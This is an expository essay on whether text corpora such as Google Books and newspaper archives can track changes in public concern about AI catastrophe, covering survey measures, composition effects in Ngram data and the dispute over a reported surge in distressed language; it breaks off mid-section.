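# Can text corpora reliably track shifts in public concern about AI catastrophe?

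## What it means to measure public concern from text

Researchers usually study public opinion by asking people questions. They can also study what people write, and this method has spread as libraries and newspapers have digitized their holdings. Researchers assemble a corpus (a collection of texts for analysis; plural corpora), track certain words or themes in it year by year, and treat the results as a record of what people thought or felt. Psychologists have used this method to study happiness, individualism and the sense of risk. Some researchers now use it to study fear of an AI catastrophe, in which AI causes human extinction or a disaster of similar scale, including through people losing control of it.

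Hills and Miani note in *A Short Primer on Historical Natural Language Processing* that most historical language studies simply count words and compute what share of the text they make up. Inferring public concern from these counts is harder, because public concern is how worried people in a population are about a danger, and the counts only describe documents.

### Four meanings of concern

In ordinary speech "concern" covers at least four things, which can move separately.

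Attention is how much people talk or write about a subject, whatever their attitude to it. *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2017) measures it as the share of New York Times articles each year that mention AI, counting an article about a chess computer the same as one about extinction. That share was lowest in 1995 and rose steeply from late 2009.

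Salience is how high people rank an issue among the issues they care about. Pollsters often measure it by asking people to name the most important problem facing the country. When Gallup (2026) asked this in July 2026, fewer than 1 in 200 American adults gave an answer related to the advance of computers or technology. Even when AI was on a list of issues to choose from, only 2% of voters picked it first in Puck's *July 2026 Voter Omnibus Topline* (2026).

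Worry is a feeling, and a survey can ask about it without asking people to rank anything. Saad (2026) reported in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* that 27% of American workers worry that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points from a year earlier. But someone can worry a lot about their job without ever thinking about extinction.

People also hold beliefs about how likely an event is. A question about AI catastrophe could ask for the chance that AI wipes out humanity, and one person might say 1% and another 20%. Pollsters also ask what people expect AI to do without asking for a probability. In *Do you think AI will be able to solve math problems* (2026), YouGov asked whether AI will solve problems that the best human mathematicians can't. A respondent who says yes may feel delight or dread. The same is partly true of catastrophe, since two people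 who both put the risk at 5% may differ greatly in how much they worry about it.

The gaps between these are large in practice. Bull (2026) reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that 64% of Americans hold that view. A few months earlier, Gallup had found that almost nobody named technology as the country's main problem. Both results can be right, because people can disapprove of something, or fear it, and still put the cost of living first.

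Salience is also an imperfect stand-in for worry because it can fall while worry stays the same. Wlezien (2003), in *On the Salience of Political Issues*, argued that the "most important problem" question mixes up how much an issue matters to a person (I) with how badly things are going on that issue (P). An issue's weight as a problem is I × P, and the respondent names the issue with the largest product. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone gives AI an importance of 0.3 and a problem score of 4, for a product of 1.2, and gives inflation 0.5 and 2, for a product of 1.0. This person names AI. If prices then rise and the problem score for inflation goes to 3, its product becomes 1.5 and the person names inflation instead. A chart of salience would show concern about AI falling, even though neither AI nor this person's view of it had changed.

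A corpus shows attention more or less directly. Salience, worry and belief a researcher has to infer.

### Two ways to survey the same public over time

Surveys that track opinion over years use one of two designs. A repeated cross-section asks a new sample the same question each time. Gallup does this with its monthly question, which it asked 1,200 randomly sampled adults by telephone in July 2026. A survey panel asks the same people again. The Pew Research Center (2026), for example, surveyed 3,554 members of its American Trends Panel in July 2026, in the panel's 196th wave.

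If a tenth of the public starts to worry about AI and another tenth stops in the same year, a repeated cross-section shows no change in the level of concern, but a panel shows whose views changed. If the panel also records what its members read, researchers can check whether those who read alarming news were the ones who became worried.

A corpus is neither a panel nor a proper cross-section. The people who wrote about AI in 1990 are mostly different people from those who wrote about it in 2015, and neither group was a random sample of the population.

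### From a worried person to a point on a chart

Someone may fear that people will lose control of AI. Several things must happen in order before that fear shows up in a trend line, and each can change while the fear stays the same.

A person's concern can appear in a corpus only if they write something. There is some reason to expect worried people to write, because people who find an issue personally important think about it more and look for more information on it, as the political science site Good Authority explains. But most worried people never write about it publicly. How many do depends on how easy writing is, so a new online forum can multiply the comments even if nobody has become more worried. Unworried people also write about AI catastrophe, to mock the idea, to review a film, or because an editor assigned the story.

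Published text also reflects editors' reasons for running a piece and, sometimes, governments' reasons for stopping one. Hills and Miani describe an index that scores how positive the words in a country's books are. The German index rose during the Second World War, but the state sponsored and censored much of what appeared then, so few historians would take the rise as evidence that Germans were getting happier.

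Text has to enter the corpus to be measured, and small accidents can keep it out. Researchers at the British Library told Hills and Miani that a change of font in one section of a newspaper could keep decades of text out of a sample, because the available methods could not digitize it. Larger shifts also occur. For example, the mix of texts in Google Books, a widely used corpus, has changed over time.

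Next, the text has to match a search term. The usual unit is the n-gram, a sequence of n words, so "risk" is a 1-gram and "loss of control" is a 3-gram. Fast and Horvitz first kept every paragraph that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". Such a filter can miss a writer who fears "superintelligence" or complains about one chatbot by name. If writers switch from the filter's terms to words like these, the count falls even if nobody's fear has changed. A filter can also match irrelevant text. Many researchers convert text to lower case before counting, and Hills and Miani warn that this makes some acronyms identical to ordinary words, as with "US" and "us". A search for "ai" would then match articles on the artist Ai Weiwei. Fast and Horvitz knew their filter kept too much and paid people to remove the irrelevant paragraphs afterwards.

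Topic models and classifiers can be used instead of search terms. A topic model is a statistical method that groups words which tend to occur together and estimates how much of each group a text contains. A classifier labels texts, for instance as expressing fear of losing control of AI or not. Either one may catch a paragraph that expresses worry without using the expected words, but everything that happened before the matching step affects them as much as it affects search terms.

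Finally, the researcher divides the matches by some total. For words, the standard measure is relative frequency, which is the count of a word or phrase divided by all the words in the corpus for that year. Without this step, almost any word would seem to be on the rise because people publish more than they used to. The choice of total also affects the result. Fast and Horvitz used two totals. They divided the number of articles mentioning AI by the number of articles the newspaper published that year, and the number expressing a given fear by the number of articles about AI.

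Whether a fear appears to be rising or falling can depend on which articles are counted in the total. In an invented example, a newspaper publishes 100,000 articles every year. In the first year, 100 are about AI, and 5 of those express fear of losing control. Some years later, 400 are about AI, and 12 express that fear. The fear has fallen from 5% to 3% of AI articles, but it has more than doubled as a percentage of all articles, from 0.005% to 0.012%. The first percentage describes the tone of writing about AI, and the second describes how often a reader of the whole paper would come across the fear. Neither measures how many readers share it.

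### When the mix of texts changes

One way for the chain to go wrong deserves its own arithmetic, because it can produce a large and smooth trend out of nothing. Most corpora contain several genres, and a word's overall frequency is an average over them, with each genre counting in proportion to its size:

overall frequency = sum over genres of (the genre's share of the corpus × the frequency within that genre)

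Suppose a corpus is 80% novels and 20% journals, and a term occurs 2 times per million words in the novels and 10 times per million in the journals. Its overall frequency is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.6 per million. If journals grow to 60% of the corpus while the term's frequency within each kind of text stays the same, its overall frequency nearly doubles, to 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 10 = 6.8 per million. A change in overall frequency that comes from the mix of texts, and not from usage within any kind of text, is called a composition effect.

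A change in the mix of genres can also hide a real decline. If journals grew to 60% of the corpus while their use of the term fell by half, to 5 per million, the overall rate would be 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 5 = 3.8 per million. That is still slightly above where it began, even though journals use the term half as often and no other genre uses it more.

Researchers can correct for a changing mix of genres by computing the frequency within each genre or by holding the genres' shares at their starting values. In the last example, fixed shares give 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 5 = 2.6, which reveals the fall. Both methods require texts labeled by genre, and the labels must be fine enough, since a label like "journals" may cover a mix of medicine and literary criticism that shifts over the decades.

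### Validity and reliability

A measure is reliable if it gives the same result when someone repeats it or slightly changes its details. It is valid if it captures what its users say it captures.

Word counts are about as reliable as a measure can be, because two people who search the same corpus for the same phrase will get the same number. When people have to judge the text, reliability depends on the question. The workers whom Fast and Horvitz paid to label paragraphs agreed 97% of the time on whether a paragraph had to do with AI, but only 70% of the time on whether it was optimistic or pessimistic. Researchers can test the reliability of a topic model by varying the number of topics, which they have to choose themselves. Hills and Miani report that small changes to this number tend to leave a similar set of topics.

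None of this settles validity. A count can come out the same every time and still track the publishing industry.

A corpus can give a badly wrong estimate of the level of public concern and still track shifts in it. It matters little if only one worried person in a thousand ever publishes anything, as long as that proportion stays the same. The steps that lead from a person's worry to a counted text must stay stable, or change in ways that a researcher can measure and correct for.

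Researchers can check a text measure by comparing it with another measure over the same years. The two sometimes agree. The same kind of book index that was misleading for wartime Germany did correlate with survey measures of life satisfaction from the 1970s on. But surveys are also imperfect, so a disagreement doesn't necessarily mean the text measure is wrong. Jennings and Wlezien compared British answers about the "most important problem" with answers about the "most important issue", found them strikingly similar, and concluded that a good survey measure of an issue's importance "remains elusive".

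### The case for using text

Despite these problems, text is worth using, mainly because there is little other evidence for most of the history of AI. When Fast and Horvitz wrote in 2017, polls on AI were recent and nobody had repeated them over time, and it is too late to survey the public of earlier decades. Fast and Horvitz used the New York Times, which had full articles back to 1986 and short abstracts back to 1956. They knew of no other corpus that reached so far back and reflected how a general audience thinks about AI. The older material is thin, though, and they found just 40 abstracts that mention AI between 1956 and 1986, the first from 1977.

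Text also arrives continuously. Gallup asks its question once a month, whereas researchers have tracked the average mood of Twitter posts daily. This advantage holds for large platforms but mostly disappears for a rare fear in a single newspaper, since Fast and Horvitz found 231 mentions of losing control of AI in thirty years, or about eight a year.

The other strong argument is that no interviewer's wording shapes what people write. Wording can greatly affect survey answers, especially about future dangers. In *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities*, Yeager, Larson and colleagues (2011) randomly assigned members of a national panel to different versions of the "most important problem" question. Asked about the most important problem facing the country today, 1% mentioned global warming or the environment, compared with 7% when asked about the world today and 14% when asked about the world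 in the future. When the question was which of the world's future problems would be the most serious "if nothing is done to stop it", 25% mentioned global warming or the environment, more than any other issue, while mentions of the economy and unemployment dropped from 49% to 10%.

An AI catastrophe is a future danger to the whole world, so Gallup's tiny figure for technology may be largely due to the words "this country today" in its question. People writing letters to newspapers or posts on forums aren't limited by that wording. A researcher's search terms do act somewhat like question wording, because they determine which expressions of fear count. But anyone can recount the same texts with different terms, whereas nobody can go back and ask the respondents of 2009 a different question.

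## How scientific texts distort word trends in Google Books

Google Books is the easiest place to go back and count words in old texts. Anyone can type a phrase into its free Ngram Viewer and get a chart of how often the phrase occurs in books, going back to 1800 or earlier. That is far more history than Fast and Horvitz could get from the New York Times. But the mix of books changes over time, and this affects the charts for technical terms such as "artificial intelligence" more than those for most words.

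### From library shelves to yearly counts

Google began scanning books in 2004. Most came from more than 40 university libraries, and publishers supplied others. *Quantitative Analysis of Culture Using Millions of Digitized Books* (Michel, Shen et al., 2011) described the first corpus that researchers built from the scans. From 15 million digitized books, they chose the 5,195,769 with the best scans and catalog records, about 4% of all books ever published. The corpus contained 361 billion English words, as well as text in six other languages.

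According to the paper's online supplement, a program scored how likely it was that the scanning software had read each volume correctly, and Michel and colleagues dropped every volume in the main English set that scored below 80%. They also tried to remove periodicals, partly because catalogs often date every issue of a journal to the year of the first. Their filter, "Serial Killer", searched the catalog records for titles containing phrases like "Journal of" and for author fields that were blank or contained words like "committee". It removed 29.4% of the English books.

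The public Google Books dataset consists of tables of n-grams one to five words long, because copyright law prevented the release of the books themselves. The tables list how many times each n-gram occurs in each year, on how many pages and in how many books. In 1861, for example, "slavery" occurred 21,460 times, on 11,687 pages of 1,208 books. The corpus has 386,434,758 words from that year, so the word's relative frequency was 55.5 per million.

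Researchers call this the 2009 version, after the year Google generated it. *Syntactic Annotations for the Google Books Ngram Corpus* (Lin, Michel and colleagues, 2012) presented a second version with better scans and catalog data. It has 8,116,746 books, of which 4,541,627 are in English and contain 468 billion words. Google has since added a 2019 version and a current one that it updates. According to Google's *Release Notes* (2024), charts can change as the company adds books and improves its scanning software, so a result is repeatable only if the researcher names a fixed version.

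The online charts now run to 2022, as does the chart of AI terms in A History of AI's *Someone Said This Would Happen*. The downloadable files lag behind, and the newest available for *Performative planning creates a values mismatch between wildfire plans and community needs* ended in 2019. ChatGPT came out at the end of November 2022, so even the online charts stop just as the public began to use AI chatbots.

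### One copy of each book

*Characterizing the Google Books corpus* (Pechenick, Danforth and Dodds, 2015) compares the corpus to a library that holds one copy of every book. A bestseller counts no more than a monograph with fifty readers, unless new editions or reprints add it again. The name "Frodo" first appears in the English Fiction set in the mid-1950s, and its frequency then declines, with a few spikes, although Tolkien's novels kept gaining readers for decades.

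Prolific authors influence the word counts in Google Books whether or not anyone reads their books. Upton Sinclair published eleven novels about Lanny Budd between 1940 and 1953. In the 2012 English Fiction set, "Lanny" is more common than "Hitler" for most of the Second World War.

Tracing a word back to its source is hard when only the counts are public. The name "Robbie" also rose steeply in fiction in the 1940s, and Pechenick and colleagues attribute this to Isaac Asimov's 1940 short story about a robot of that name. But Lanny Budd's father is also called Robbie, and eleven long novels are a much more likely source than one short story. Someone looking for early public interest in intelligent machines could easily have mistaken that rise for evidence of it.

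The tables contain the data for a partial remedy. Michel and colleagues suggest using the share of books that contain an n-gram, since different books usually have different authors. Sinclair's novels would then count as eleven books, however often Lanny appears in them. This limits the influence of one author's repetition, but an unread book still counts as much as a bestseller.

### Finding the words that changed most

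Pechenick and colleagues compared the whole vocabulary of one period with that of another and ranked every word by how much it contributed to the difference. Most studies of Google Books instead plot the frequency of a few words chosen in advance.

Let p be a word's share of all the words in the first period and q its share in the second. A common measure of the difference between two such sets of shares is the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

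D_KL(P‖Q) = sum over words of p × log₂(p/q)

It gives the average number of bits per word that someone would waste by encoding text from the first period with a code designed for the second. It becomes infinite if even one word from the first period is missing in the second, which often happens with real vocabularies. The Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids this by comparing each period with M, the average of the two, in which a word's share is m = (p + q)/2:

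D_JS(P‖Q) = ½ × [D_KL(P‖M) + D_KL(Q‖M)]

The result is 0 if the two periods use all words equally often and 1 bit if they have no words in common. It is also a sum over words, so each word has its own contribution, with r = p/m:

contribution = m × ½ × [r log₂ r + (2 − r) log₂(2 − r)]

The part after m is 0 for a word whose share stays the same and 1 for a word that occurs in only one of the periods. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one word rises from 10 to 30 per million and another from 0 to 20 per million. Both gain 20 per million, but the first contributes about 3.8 millionths of a bit and the second contributes 10 millionths because it is new. A very common word that falls from 50,000 to 40,000 per million contributes about 400 millionths. Punctuation marks and words like "the" can therefore rank high on the list after a modest change. They are useful evidence because no author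 chooses them to make a point.

Pechenick and colleagues averaged word frequencies within each decade and compared every pair of decades from 1800 on. Some of the changes match historical events, which suggests the corpus reflects what people were writing about. "War", "Hitler", "Nazi" and "aircraft" rose between the 1930s and the 1940s, and "nuclear" and "Vietnam" rose between the 1940s and the 1960s. But "nuclear" occurs in physics textbooks and reactor manuals as well as in books about the bomb, so its rise doesn't show how much of the new text expressed fear.

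### The growth of scientific text

In the full English set of 2012, the opening and closing parentheses contribute most to the difference between the 1950s and the 1980s, and both became much more common. Years such as "1979" make up 19 of the top 30 contributors. The word "al", as in the "et al." of academic citations, is 26th, and "computer", "model", "data", "percent" and "Figure" are all in the top 40. Pechenick and colleagues think these changes reflect a growing share of scientific writing in the corpus.

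The words "Figure" and "figure" illustrate the shift toward scientific texts. Google's tables count the two forms separately. Scientific texts capitalize the word when they refer to a numbered diagram, whereas most other writing uses the lowercase form. In both the 2009 and 2012 versions of the full English data set, "Figure" becomes more common than "figure" during the 1960s.

The 2009 English Fiction set shows the same crossover about a decade later, which shouldn't happen in fiction. Between the 1950s and the 1980s, "patients" was the 13th-largest contributor to the change in that set, and "drug", "response" and "therapy" were also in the top 60. Pechenick and colleagues concluded that the set contained a large amount of medical literature. Michel and colleagues had warned that the fiction label was crude and covered scholarly books about fiction, and they had excluded the set from their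 own analyses.

Google filtered the 2012 English Fiction set more strictly than the 2009 one, and it contains far fewer words. Its language changes between the 1950s and the 1980s in ways that a reader of novels would recognize, such as more contractions, more profanity, more "she" and fewer semicolons. "Data", "percent" and "Figure" stay rare and fairly steady in frequency. Pechenick and colleagues found that the 2012 fiction set was the only English set they examined that professional texts didn't heavily affect, though Sinclair's novels show that it has other problems.

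The growth of scientific text casts doubt on one of the best-known findings from the corpus. Michel and colleagues used mentions of a year to measure interest in its events. Mentions of "1880" took until 1912 to fall to half their peak, while mentions of "1973" took only until 1983, and they concluded that society was forgetting its past faster. But scientific papers cite other papers by year, and most of those papers are recent. The peaks for successive years grow higher in the full English set but not in the 2012 fiction set, so the apparent change in collective memory may have come from scientific citations.

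The case against the full English sets is strong but indirect. Google doesn't publish a list of the books, so Pechenick and colleagues inferred the mix from the vocabulary. Some of the rise of "al" could come from scholars citing each other more, with no increase in the number of scholarly books. The periodicals filter doesn't rule out a large number of journals, because it relied on catalog entries, which can be wrong or incomplete, and it was never meant to remove academic books. More scholarly books and more citations in them are both a problem for measuring public concern, because neither would mean that public concern had changed.

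### AI terms in the book counts

The Association of Research Libraries (2019) found a distinct spike in "artificial intelligence" in Google Books in the late 1980s and early 1990s. A reader who commented on Language Log's *The history of "artificial intelligence"* put the peak at around 1986. The technical field has a very similar history. Communications of the ACM's *How the AI Boom Went Bust* describes a government-funded AI bubble in the 1980s. Communications of the ACM also reports that attendance at AI conferences peaked in 1986, dropped sharply and reached its low around 1999. More researchers and more money mean more textbooks and conference volumes, which university libraries buy, so the spike may reflect growth in the field rather than public excitement or fear.

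The spike could therefore be largely due to a change in the mix of books in the corpus. A growing share of technical books also lowers the relative frequency of words they seldom use, like "afraid" or "dread". Together, these changes could make it seem that society was writing more about AI and becoming less emotional overall.

Google built one English set with a controlled mix of books, the 2009 "English One Million". Michel and colleagues took at most 6,174 books from any year and matched their subjects to those of the books published that year. This corrects for which books libraries happened to own, but not for changes in what publishers produced. Google notes that the set therefore has more computer books in 2000 than in 1980.

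In the 2012 fiction set, "computer" has climbed since the 1960s while the other technical words stayed level. Scientific texts can't easily explain that rise, so novelists probably wrote about computers more. That is decent evidence of attention to computers, but word counts don't distinguish a computer that runs a bank from one that destroys a city.

The abbreviation "AI" is harder to count than "artificial intelligence". In many typefaces a capital I looks the same as a lowercase l, so scanning software can confuse "AI" with "Al", which is a man's name, the symbol for aluminum and the first part of many Arabic names. Michel and colleagues advise caution with all short words, because one misread letter can turn "hot" into "hat". They report that Google reads over 98% of words correctly in modern English books, but that may not be enough for a rare word that resembles a common one. Suppose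 "Al" occurs 20 times per million words and "AI" only once. If 2% of the "Al"s are misread as "AI", they add 0.4 false "AI"s per million and inflate the count by 40%. An increase in books about someone named Al could therefore look like growing interest in AI.

Even when "AI" is read correctly, it may not mean artificial intelligence. McCarty (2022) pointed out in *AI vs artificial intelligence* that it also stands for artificial insemination. The full phrase has had other meanings too. Language Log found it in a 1792 commentary on Euclid, where it means something like expert understanding, and eight times in a 1907 book called *The Degeneracy of Aristocracy*, where it means a kind of unnatural trickery. In the 1980s the phrase mostly referred to programs that follow hand-written rules, and now it mostly refers to systems that learn from data, so one line on a chart can combine fears about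 two quite different technologies.

Google Books may also miss many expressions of fear because its n-gram data leave out rare phrases. Michel and colleagues excluded every n-gram that occurred fewer than 40 times in the whole corpus, so that nobody could use one to identify a book. Google now says an n-gram must appear in at least 40 books, which is a stricter rule, and the Ngram Viewer shows a flat line at zero for anything below that. The original threshold is low, at about one occurrence in nine billion words of English. But people can express fear of an AI catastrophe in hundreds of ways, from "AI could wipe us out" to "the machines will finish us", and each exact wording may be too rare to appear. Lin and colleagues note that n-grams below the threshold can add up to a large share of a text.

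Phrases that pass the threshold may still be too rare to show a trend. The 2009 version has about 8 billion words from the year 2000, across all languages. A phrase that occurs once per billion words would appear eight times that year, and one more book that used it eight times would double the count.

The n-gram tables also cut each sentence into pieces of at most five words. Fast and Horvitz were able to ask people to read a whole paragraph and judge whether it expressed fear of losing control of AI. The tables don't show whether "AI" and "extinction" occurred on the same page unless both words fall within the same five-word piece.

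It is also hard to date changes in concern from Google Books. Pechenick and colleagues cite research on emotional language that suggests events take roughly a decade to affect books. If fear of AI takes as long to reach print, the books of 2022 reflect the mood of about 2012, and a researcher would have to shift the series before comparing it with a survey. A researcher who doesn't know the right lag in advance could easily try several and keep the one that fits. The Ngram Viewer's smoothing blurs dates further. At a setting of 3, it averages each year with the three years on either side, so a jump in 2015 starts to raise the line in 2012.

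### What better methods can repair

Younes and Reips (2019), in *Guideline for improving the reliability of Google Ngram studies*, recommend five checks, preferably in combination: comparing several languages, checking English results against the fiction set, including other forms of each word, adding synonyms, and standardizing the frequencies. Only about 3% of the earlier psychological studies they reviewed had both used synonyms and standardized in any way.

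They tested the checks on 20 religious words, such as "prayer" and "heaven", in books from 1900 to 2000. In the simplest method, a researcher adds up the words' frequencies, so the most common word dominates. To give each word equal weight, the researcher can convert it to z-scores, which means subtracting the word's average over the century from its frequency in each year and dividing by its standard deviation. A separate adjustment compares the words with very common ones like "the", whose frequency ought to stay level if the corpus does. Younes and Reips propose doing both at once:

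score for a year = sum of the religious words' z-scores − sum of the common words' z-scores

The table gives the correlation between the year and the result, where −1 is a perfectly straight decline and +1 a perfectly straight rise.

| Method | American English | Italian |
|---|---|---|
| Frequencies added up | −0.89 | −0.64 |
| Equal weight for each word | −0.88 | +0.24 |
| Frequencies divided by that of the most common word | −0.71 | −0.76 |
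| Equal weights, minus common words | −0.49 | +0.51 |
| The same, with synonyms and more frequent word forms | −0.72 | −0.14 (not significant) |

The American decline appears with every method. The Italian trend changes direction three times, and a researcher who tried only one method could have reported either a religious revival or a collapse. A study of AI fear that reports only one word list and one method deserves suspicion for the same reason.

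Tracking synonyms would help a good deal with changes in vocabulary. Michel and colleagues give the example of "the Great War", which faded from books after 1941 as writers switched to "World War I". A list that included "thinking machines", "machine intelligence" and "superintelligence" would be less sensitive to such a switch and to scanning errors in any one term. But it still would not distinguish a warning of extinction from an optimistic textbook.

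Standardizing against common words can exaggerate false increases in the frequency of technical terms. The frequency of "the" fell by about a fifth over the twentieth century. In the previous section's example, journals' growing share of the corpus produced a false increase of 89% in a term's frequency. If the frequency of "the" fell by a fifth over the same period, dividing by it would turn that increase into one of 136%.

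Comparing languages helps rule out local accidents, such as one prolific novelist. It offers less protection against a change that affects many countries at once, and scientific publishing grew in most of them. The fiction set is a better check on that growth. *The impact of terrorist attacks on cultural values as expressed in books* tests its results on fiction because the share of science books changes from decade to decade. For AI, the drawback of the fiction set is that rebellious machines are a stock plot, so a run of robot novels may reflect the sales of earlier ones rather than growing public concern.

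None of the five checks shows how many people read a book, or what kind of book a word came from. Younes and Reips faced this problem with Russian books, in which religious words dropped around the 1920s, stayed low and rose again in the 1990s. The pattern fits the Soviet campaign against religion, but many Russians had kept their faith in private, so the counts were a poor guide to belief. Younes and Reips also concede, citing the linguist Alexander Koplenig, that a change in the mix of books could have produced some of the pattern. To find out, they would have needed to know which books were in the corpus each year, and Google releases the counts without that information.

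## The disputed surge of distressed language in books after 2000

In *Historical language records reveal a surge of cognitive distortions in recent decades*, Bollen, ten Thij and colleagues (2021) asked whether a whole society can become more depressed. They searched the newest version of Google Books for signs of cognitive distortions, which are overly negative and inaccurate ways of thinking that often accompany depression and anxiety. They found a steep rise in distressed language, mostly after 2000, even though a growing share of scientific text should make books look less emotional over time. One of the twelve types of distortion they tracked is catastrophizing, so the study faces many of the same problems as a count of fears about AI.

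### Counting distorted thinking

With help from experts in cognitive behavioral therapy, the researchers wrote 241 short English phrases, such as "everyone thinks", "still feels" and "I am a". The translated lists are longer, with 435 Spanish and 296 German phrases, because those languages have more word endings. A phrase counts regardless of the words around it, so "I am a lady" scores the same as "I am a loser". The researchers had earlier found that people with depression use the phrases more than a random sample of people. But that finding concerns people describing their own lives, and a novelist can write "I am a" for a cheerful character.

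Bollen and colleagues searched about 9.0 million American, 3.8 million German and 1.7 million Spanish books. They divided each phrase's yearly count by the number of sentences published, which they estimated from periods, question marks and exclamation points. They then converted each phrase's series to z-scores, using its average and standard deviation from 1895 to 2019, and plotted the median z-score across phrases.

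The American curve fell for most of the twentieth century and reached its lowest point in 1978. It then climbed, faster after 1999 and faster again after 2007, and ended almost two standard deviations above its earlier levels. The Spanish curve turned upward in 1984. The German curve peaked after each world war, stayed flat from the 1950s to 2007, and then jumped by nearly two standard deviations. Bollen and colleagues suggested inequality, the recession that began in 2007 and social media as possible causes, but said their data couldn't establish any of them.

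### What the random phrases rule out

A curve like this could rise for reasons unrelated to distress, such as the experts choosing phrases that sound modern. To check, Bollen and colleagues built a null model, which estimates how the curve would look if there were nothing special about their phrases. They drew 10,000 sets of 241 random phrases from Google Books. Each set had the same number of one-word phrases, two-word phrases and so on as the real list, and each phrase had to occur in at least 100 of the 125 years. They ran the same calculation on every set and marked the range that held the middle 95% of the results in each year. In recent decades the real curves lie well above that range in all three languages.

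Comparing the real phrases with random ones is a good test for errors that affect all phrases alike. If the team had underestimated the number of sentences in 2010, for example, the random phrases would have risen too.

Comparison with random phrases is a poor test for a change in genre. Random phrases come from law reports, chemistry books and novels, so when novels make up more of the corpus, some of these phrases become more common and others less. But phrases built from "I", "he thinks" and "never" would mostly rise together. Bollen and colleagues matched the random phrases on length and years of coverage, but not on how common they are in fiction.

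The range is also narrow because averaging unrelated series cancels out much of their variation. The average of 241 such series, each with a standard deviation of 1, has a standard deviation of 1/√241, or about 0.06. If every pair of series had a correlation of 0.3, the figure would be about 0.55, more than eight times as large. Phrases that share a style can rise and fall together, so their average can easily fall outside the range, whatever caused the change.

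The American curve did fall below the range, from the 1920s to the 1990s. The growth of scientific text, where "I am a" is rare, is a more likely explanation than an unusual lack of distorted thinking among Americans during the Great Depression and the Second World War. In a forum post with the same title as the paper, a reader noted that "I", "me" and "my" also declined slowly through the twentieth century and then spiked. More first-person narration might explain the whole curve.

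### Where the newer books came from

Bollen and colleagues argued that more scientific texts would have lowered their curve, so the rise must have happened despite them. But this assumes that the share of scientific texts kept growing after 2000.

The historian Benjamin Schmidt argued in a Twitter thread that distressed language had not surged. Broadstreet's *Friends Don't Let Friends Use Google NGrams* (2021) summarizes his argument. Google scanned the older books in its corpus in libraries, but newer books came from publishers that had agreements with Google, so the mix changed dramatically around 2000. Research libraries buy few romance novels, while publishers supply whatever they sell. Many publishers also sell reprints of old books, and Schmidt noticed that "thou", "thy" and "thee" all spiked around 2016, although people had not started using those words again. The amount of fiction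 also grew greatly, which made words like "toes" and "hair" more common.

Schmidt, Piantadosi and Mahowald then made the case formally in *Uncontrolled corpus composition drives an apparent surge in cognitive distortions* (2021), a letter to the journal that had published the study. They showed that the more typical a word is of fiction, the more its use tended to rise. They also showed that the distortion phrases rose and fell with the individual words in them. Bollen and colleagues replied that this was bound to happen, because nobody can write "completely bad" without "completely" and "bad". That is true, but it also suggests that the experts' careful choice of phrases may have added little to what ordinary words like "completely" would have shown.

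Neither side could look up which books Google had added. Schmidt said the 2019 version seemed "basically undocumented" (quoted in New Savanna, 2021).

Some of the best evidence for the objection comes from a paper Bollen co-wrote, *The rise and fall of rationality in language* (Scheffer, van de Leemput and colleagues, 2021). Scheffer and colleagues estimated that fiction made up about 5% of the English data until 1975 and about 35% in recent years. The American distortion curve turned upward in 1978. They also wrote that Google may have shifted from libraries to publishers as its source of books after 2004–2007, and that this could explain why emotional language accelerated around 2007 in many languages. The German jump also dates from 2007. A change in Google's sources fits such a sudden jump better than the recession does, since most books published that year were written before the recession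 began.

The German peaks after the two wars are harder to dismiss. Bollen and colleagues present them as proof that their phrases respond to real distress, and they may be right. But publishing shrank in wartime, and the books that were still published were probably a different mix. Another index, described in the first section, rated Germany's books as increasingly positive during one of those wars.

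### Does removing fiction settle it?

In *Reply to Schmidt et al.* (2021), Bollen and colleagues accepted that their phrases are about 43% more common in fiction than in English overall. They calculated that the growth of fiction would raise the phrases' frequency by only 16% from 1980 to 2019, much less than the rise they had observed. They then subtracted the counts of the English Fiction set from those of the full English set, and the curve hardly changed.

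The 16% figure is plausible. If fiction grows from 5% to 35% of the text, the composition formula gives a rise of 14% to 25%, depending on which year's overall average the 43% refers to. But the reply doesn't give the observed rise as a percentage, and the published curve is in standard deviations. The size of a 16% rise on that scale depends on how much a phrase's rate normally varies from year to year. It is two standard deviations if the yearly rate typically differs from its long-run average by 8%, but only 0.4 if it typically differs by 40%. The American curve ended about two standard deviations above its earlier levels.

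Subtracting fiction has a similar weakness. Bollen and colleagues reran their analysis on the remaining text, but the analysis divides each series by its own standard deviation. A phrase that stays at 100 per million until 2000 and then jumps to 140 therefore gets exactly the same z-scores as one that jumps to 120. Real series also fluctuate from year to year, so the smaller jump would look somewhat smaller. Still, the curve could look much the same without fiction even if fiction accounted for a good part of the rise.

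The subtraction also removes only the books that Google labels as fiction. Scheffer and colleagues did the same subtraction and wrote that the result "cannot be considered free of fiction". Even if every label were correct, the memoirs, self-help books and reprints that publishers supply would remain, many of which are full of phrases such as "I am a" and "everyone thinks". However, Scheffer and colleagues found that emotional and intuitive words surged less after they removed the labeled fiction, and they attributed the difference to fiction's growing share.

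The subtraction shows that labeled fiction did not produce the entire surge. It doesn't show that the surge would remain after accounting for the change from libraries to publishers as the source of books, which was the broader objection. Bollen and colleagues also replied that their null model "specifically controls for such changes in corpus composition", but the model's random phrases can't do that unless they are as common in fiction as the distressed phrases. On the evidence so far, the surge is not a reliable sign that people became more distressed.

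A better test would track the phrases within fixed categories of books. Broadstreet recommends HathiTrust+Bookworm, a tool Schmidt helped build, which can separate library books by subject class and place of publication. The Corpus of Historical American English is another option because it keeps its genres balanced in every decade, but it has only 400 million words and ends in the 2000s. As *Diachronic semantic change in language* points out, a fixed balance can also hide real changes in what the public likes to read. If frightened people bought more disaster novels, holding fiction's share constant would remove some of the evidence of their fear.

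### Newspapers and Google searches

Looking for a trend elsewhere is another way to find out whether it is peculiar to Google Books. Nobody seems to have done this with the 241 phrases, but Scheffer and colleagues did it with related words. They tracked the 5,000 most common words in English and in Spanish and found that many words for feelings and personal experience declined until about 1980 and then surged. They compared a list of "intuition" words with a list of "rationality" words such as "data" and "analysis". The intuition list mixes "fear" and "doubt" with "soft" and "sweet".

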